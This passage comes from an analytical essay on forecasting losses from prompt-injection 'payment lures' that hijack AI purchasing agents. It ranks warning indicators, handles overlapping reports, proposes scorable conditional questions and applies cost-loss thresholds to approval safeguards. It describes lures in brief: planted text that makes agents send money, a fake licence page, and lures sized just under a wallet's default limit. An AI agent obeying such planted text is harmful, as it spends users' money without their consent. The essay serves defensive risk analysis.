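| A large vendor lets agents buy from unfamiliar sellers without approval | Very large, since exposure could rise a hundredfold | Probably weeks or months before most losses |
| Decoy agents start to encounter many more payment lures | Very large, since the encounter rate could rise a hundredfold | Possibly before permissions open |
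| Vendors disclose a sharp rise in unattended purchases | Large | While exposure is rising |
| Lures name one wallet's tools or ask for just under its default limit | Moderate to large | Probably weeks or months before losses |
| A popular payment agent switches to a model that obeys more lures | Moderate, up to about tenfold | On the day of the switch, or earlier if someone tests the model |
| A regulator or card network removes a barrier to unattended payments | Moderate if vendors were waiting for it, otherwise small | Months or more |
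| Investigators confirm a loss | Large | After harm has begun, and perhaps long after |
| Researchers find more general lures | Small | Already happening |
| Companies announce partnerships or publish surveys | Small | A year or more |

Early indicators tend to be weaker than later ones. Decoy agents are the main exception, because researchers can use them to measure the encounter rate without giving real agents more authority. They are therefore a good use of research money.

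*CruxBench* suggests caution about rankings like this. Dai and colleagues asked language models to propose events that would shift prediction markets on 293 questions, then measured how much prices moved when those events were settled. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random dates. McCaslin and colleagues also had just eight forecasters rate most of their questions. A forecaster can test this ranking by recording their forecast before and after each indicator is settled. One case would reveal little, because nobody sees how the forecast would have changed if the event had gone the other way, but the average over many cases would show which kinds of indicator were useful.

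### Reports that repeat the same evidence

The accounts of the fake licence page all come from one investigation, though they can look like several pieces of evidence. Zscaler discovered the page, SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* reported Zscaler's findings, and the OECD monitor then created an incident entry from press coverage.

Suppose the investigation is twice as likely to turn up such a page if serious losses are near as if they are not. Finding one should then raise a forecast from 20% to 33%. Someone who read five accounts and treated them as independent would double the odds five times and get 89%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "correlation neglect" for treating overlapping signals as independent.

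Separate studies can also draw on the same data. Both Khodayari et al. and Google searched Common Crawl, which leaves out most social media and any site that refuses its crawler. If payment lures are spreading mainly on social media, both counts will miss them. The 32% rise that SecurityWeek reported is Google's figure, so it isn't independent evidence.

Two estimates can also agree by accident. Nakibly and Babo call their 16 findings per million GitHub items comparable to roughly 13 per million pages on the open web. But the web figure seems to include injections that Khodayari and colleagues found outside Common Crawl, and most of the GitHub findings were not attacks, so the similarity is not evidence that attacks are equally common in both places.

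A shared commercial motive is harder to correct for than shared data. Several companies that publish lures also sell protection against them, and would probably publish a striking example whether or not the danger was growing. Agent vendors have the opposite incentive when they report their models' resistance. Banks also have an interest, because they may have to refund victims. *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) appears to describe the same September warning as the bank coalition report cited earlier.

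A forecaster can reduce these errors by grouping reports that draw on the same original data and updating once per group. It also helps to ask, for each group, how likely the company would have been to publish the result if the threat were small. A finding that goes against the publisher's interest, such as Nakibly and Babo's finding that attacks on GitHub are rare, deserves more weight.

### Questions that can be scored

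As the previous section suggested, separate questions about permissions and incidents can show where a forecast went wrong.

A question about permission could read: "By 31 December 2027, will OpenAI, Google, Meta or Amazon let US consumers authorise an agent to buy from sellers they have not named, without approving each purchase?" The companies' help pages would be the source for the answer, and a named judge would settle unclear cases. The question should state that a trial with invited testers does not count.

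The conditional question would then be: "If so, will the AI Incident Database list at least one case in which such an agent obeyed planted text and sent money within 12 months of the first launch?" The judge should again allow six months for late entries. If no company grants the permission by the deadline, nobody is scored on the conditional question. A companion question should cover incidents in 2028 if no company has granted the permission.

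Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) uses a similar structure for McCaslin and colleagues' questions. Forecasters on the site estimate how likely the final outcome and four indicators are, then estimate the final outcome again assuming each indicator does or does not occur.

Under the original inputs with 5% detection, the chance of at least one recorded incident is 63% if permissions open widely and 1% if they stay narrow. The overall chance is

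0.3 × 63% + 0.7 × 1% ≈ 20%

This is less than half the 43% chance that an incident will occur, because most incidents would go unrecorded.

Another forecaster might also arrive at 20% by giving permissions a 90% chance of opening widely and a recorded incident a 22% chance if they do. The two forecasters agree on the overall probability but give very different probabilities for the two steps. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests borrowing someone else's breakdown of a problem and filling in one's own probabilities, which would quickly reveal this disagreement.

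The permission question is only a proxy for the wide scenario. A company could offer the setting and find that few people use it, as happened when British banks were allowed to raise their contactless limits. A third question about the number of unattended purchases would be better, but only if vendors commit to publishing that number.

A conditional forecast also doesn't show what granting the permission would cause. Vendors may grant it only once their safeguards are very good, so incidents could be rare when they do. That wouldn't mean granting it today would be equally safe.

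Forecasters learn nothing from a void question, so they should ask the same pair of questions about several permissions. Permission for coding agents to use payment cards and permission for agents to settle business invoices would be good candidates, since those could be granted earlier.

### When to add a safeguard

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when a warning justifies the cost of protection. Richardson, in *Predictability and Economic Value*, uses it to show how the benefit of the same forecast varies between users. If protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, it is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is greater than C/L. Most safeguards for agents prevent only some losses. For a safeguard that prevents a share s of them, the threshold is

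C/(sL)

Suppose asking a shopper to approve a purchase takes one cent's worth of their time and prevents 90% of the remaining losses, which average $200 each. Approval is then worthwhile if the risk exceeds about 56 incidents per million purchases. The risk in the worked forecast is 0.02 per million at the lower encounter rate and two per million at the higher one, so on these numbers, asking for approval of every purchase would not be worth shoppers' time.

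Requiring approval only for purchases from unfamiliar sellers could make sense. Suppose these are 1% of purchases but account for almost all hijacked payments. The risk per purchase from an unfamiliar seller is then about two per million at the lower encounter rate and 200 per million at the higher one. Requiring approval is worthwhile if the probability of the higher rate is above about 27%. The forecaster's initial probability of 20% is below that threshold, and a year without a confirmed loss would reduce it further. One confirmed loss would raise it to 90%, which is enough to justify requiring approval.

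The threshold varies widely between users. If an employee's check of an $88,000 invoice costs $1 and prevents 90% of losses, it is worthwhile if the risk is at least 13 per million. But if shoppers get used to pressing "approve" and catch just 30% of bad purchases, their threshold rises from 56 to 167 per million.

There is a reasonable case for adding safeguards before losses appear, because at 5% detection about 20 incidents will have occurred, on average, for each one recorded. Attackers could also adapt after permissions are widened. Wide permissions and the higher encounter rate are expected to produce 2,000 incidents. A further tenfold rise in encounters and a compliance rate of 20% would bring that to 200,000 incidents and $40 million of losses. Requiring approval for all one billion purchases would cost about $10 million and prevent $36 million of those losses. The requirement would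 be worthwhile if this outcome had a probability of more than about 28%, even though it looks wasteful under the original inputs.

The same uncertainty is also a reason to wait for better evidence. The $40 million depends on several unfavourable changes happening together, while shoppers would bear the cost of approval every day. One cent is a low estimate of that cost if an agent has to wait hours for its user to respond. Du and colleagues argue that defences that restrict actions can make agents substantially less useful on complex tasks, although most of these researchers work for Perplexity, which sells agents. Waiting costs less if refunds are easy and a vendor can restore approval within hours.

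Companies may not weigh these costs as their customers do. A vendor that loses sales when it adds a confirmation step, but doesn't pay for fraud, will set its threshold too high, while a bank that pays for fraud but gains little from agents' purchases will set it too low. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) notes that Google's payment protocol records what each party to a purchase was shown, but that these records don't help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve. Rules about who bears the loss could bring these thresholds closer together.

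A vendor could also grant the permission in stages, perhaps starting with 10 million unattended purchases a year, requiring approval for unfamiliar sellers, and checking enough transactions to detect 30% of incidents. At the higher encounter rate, approval would cut the expected incidents from 20 to about two, of which the vendor would expect to record about 0.6. A year without a recorded loss would therefore be only about 1.8 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. The vendor could learn more by also investigating the purchases that shoppers reject, which would include about 18 hijacked payments at the higher rate but about 0.2 at the lower one. Even a clear result would be weaker evidence about a billion purchases, because attackers might not have enough reason to adapt to a small trial.
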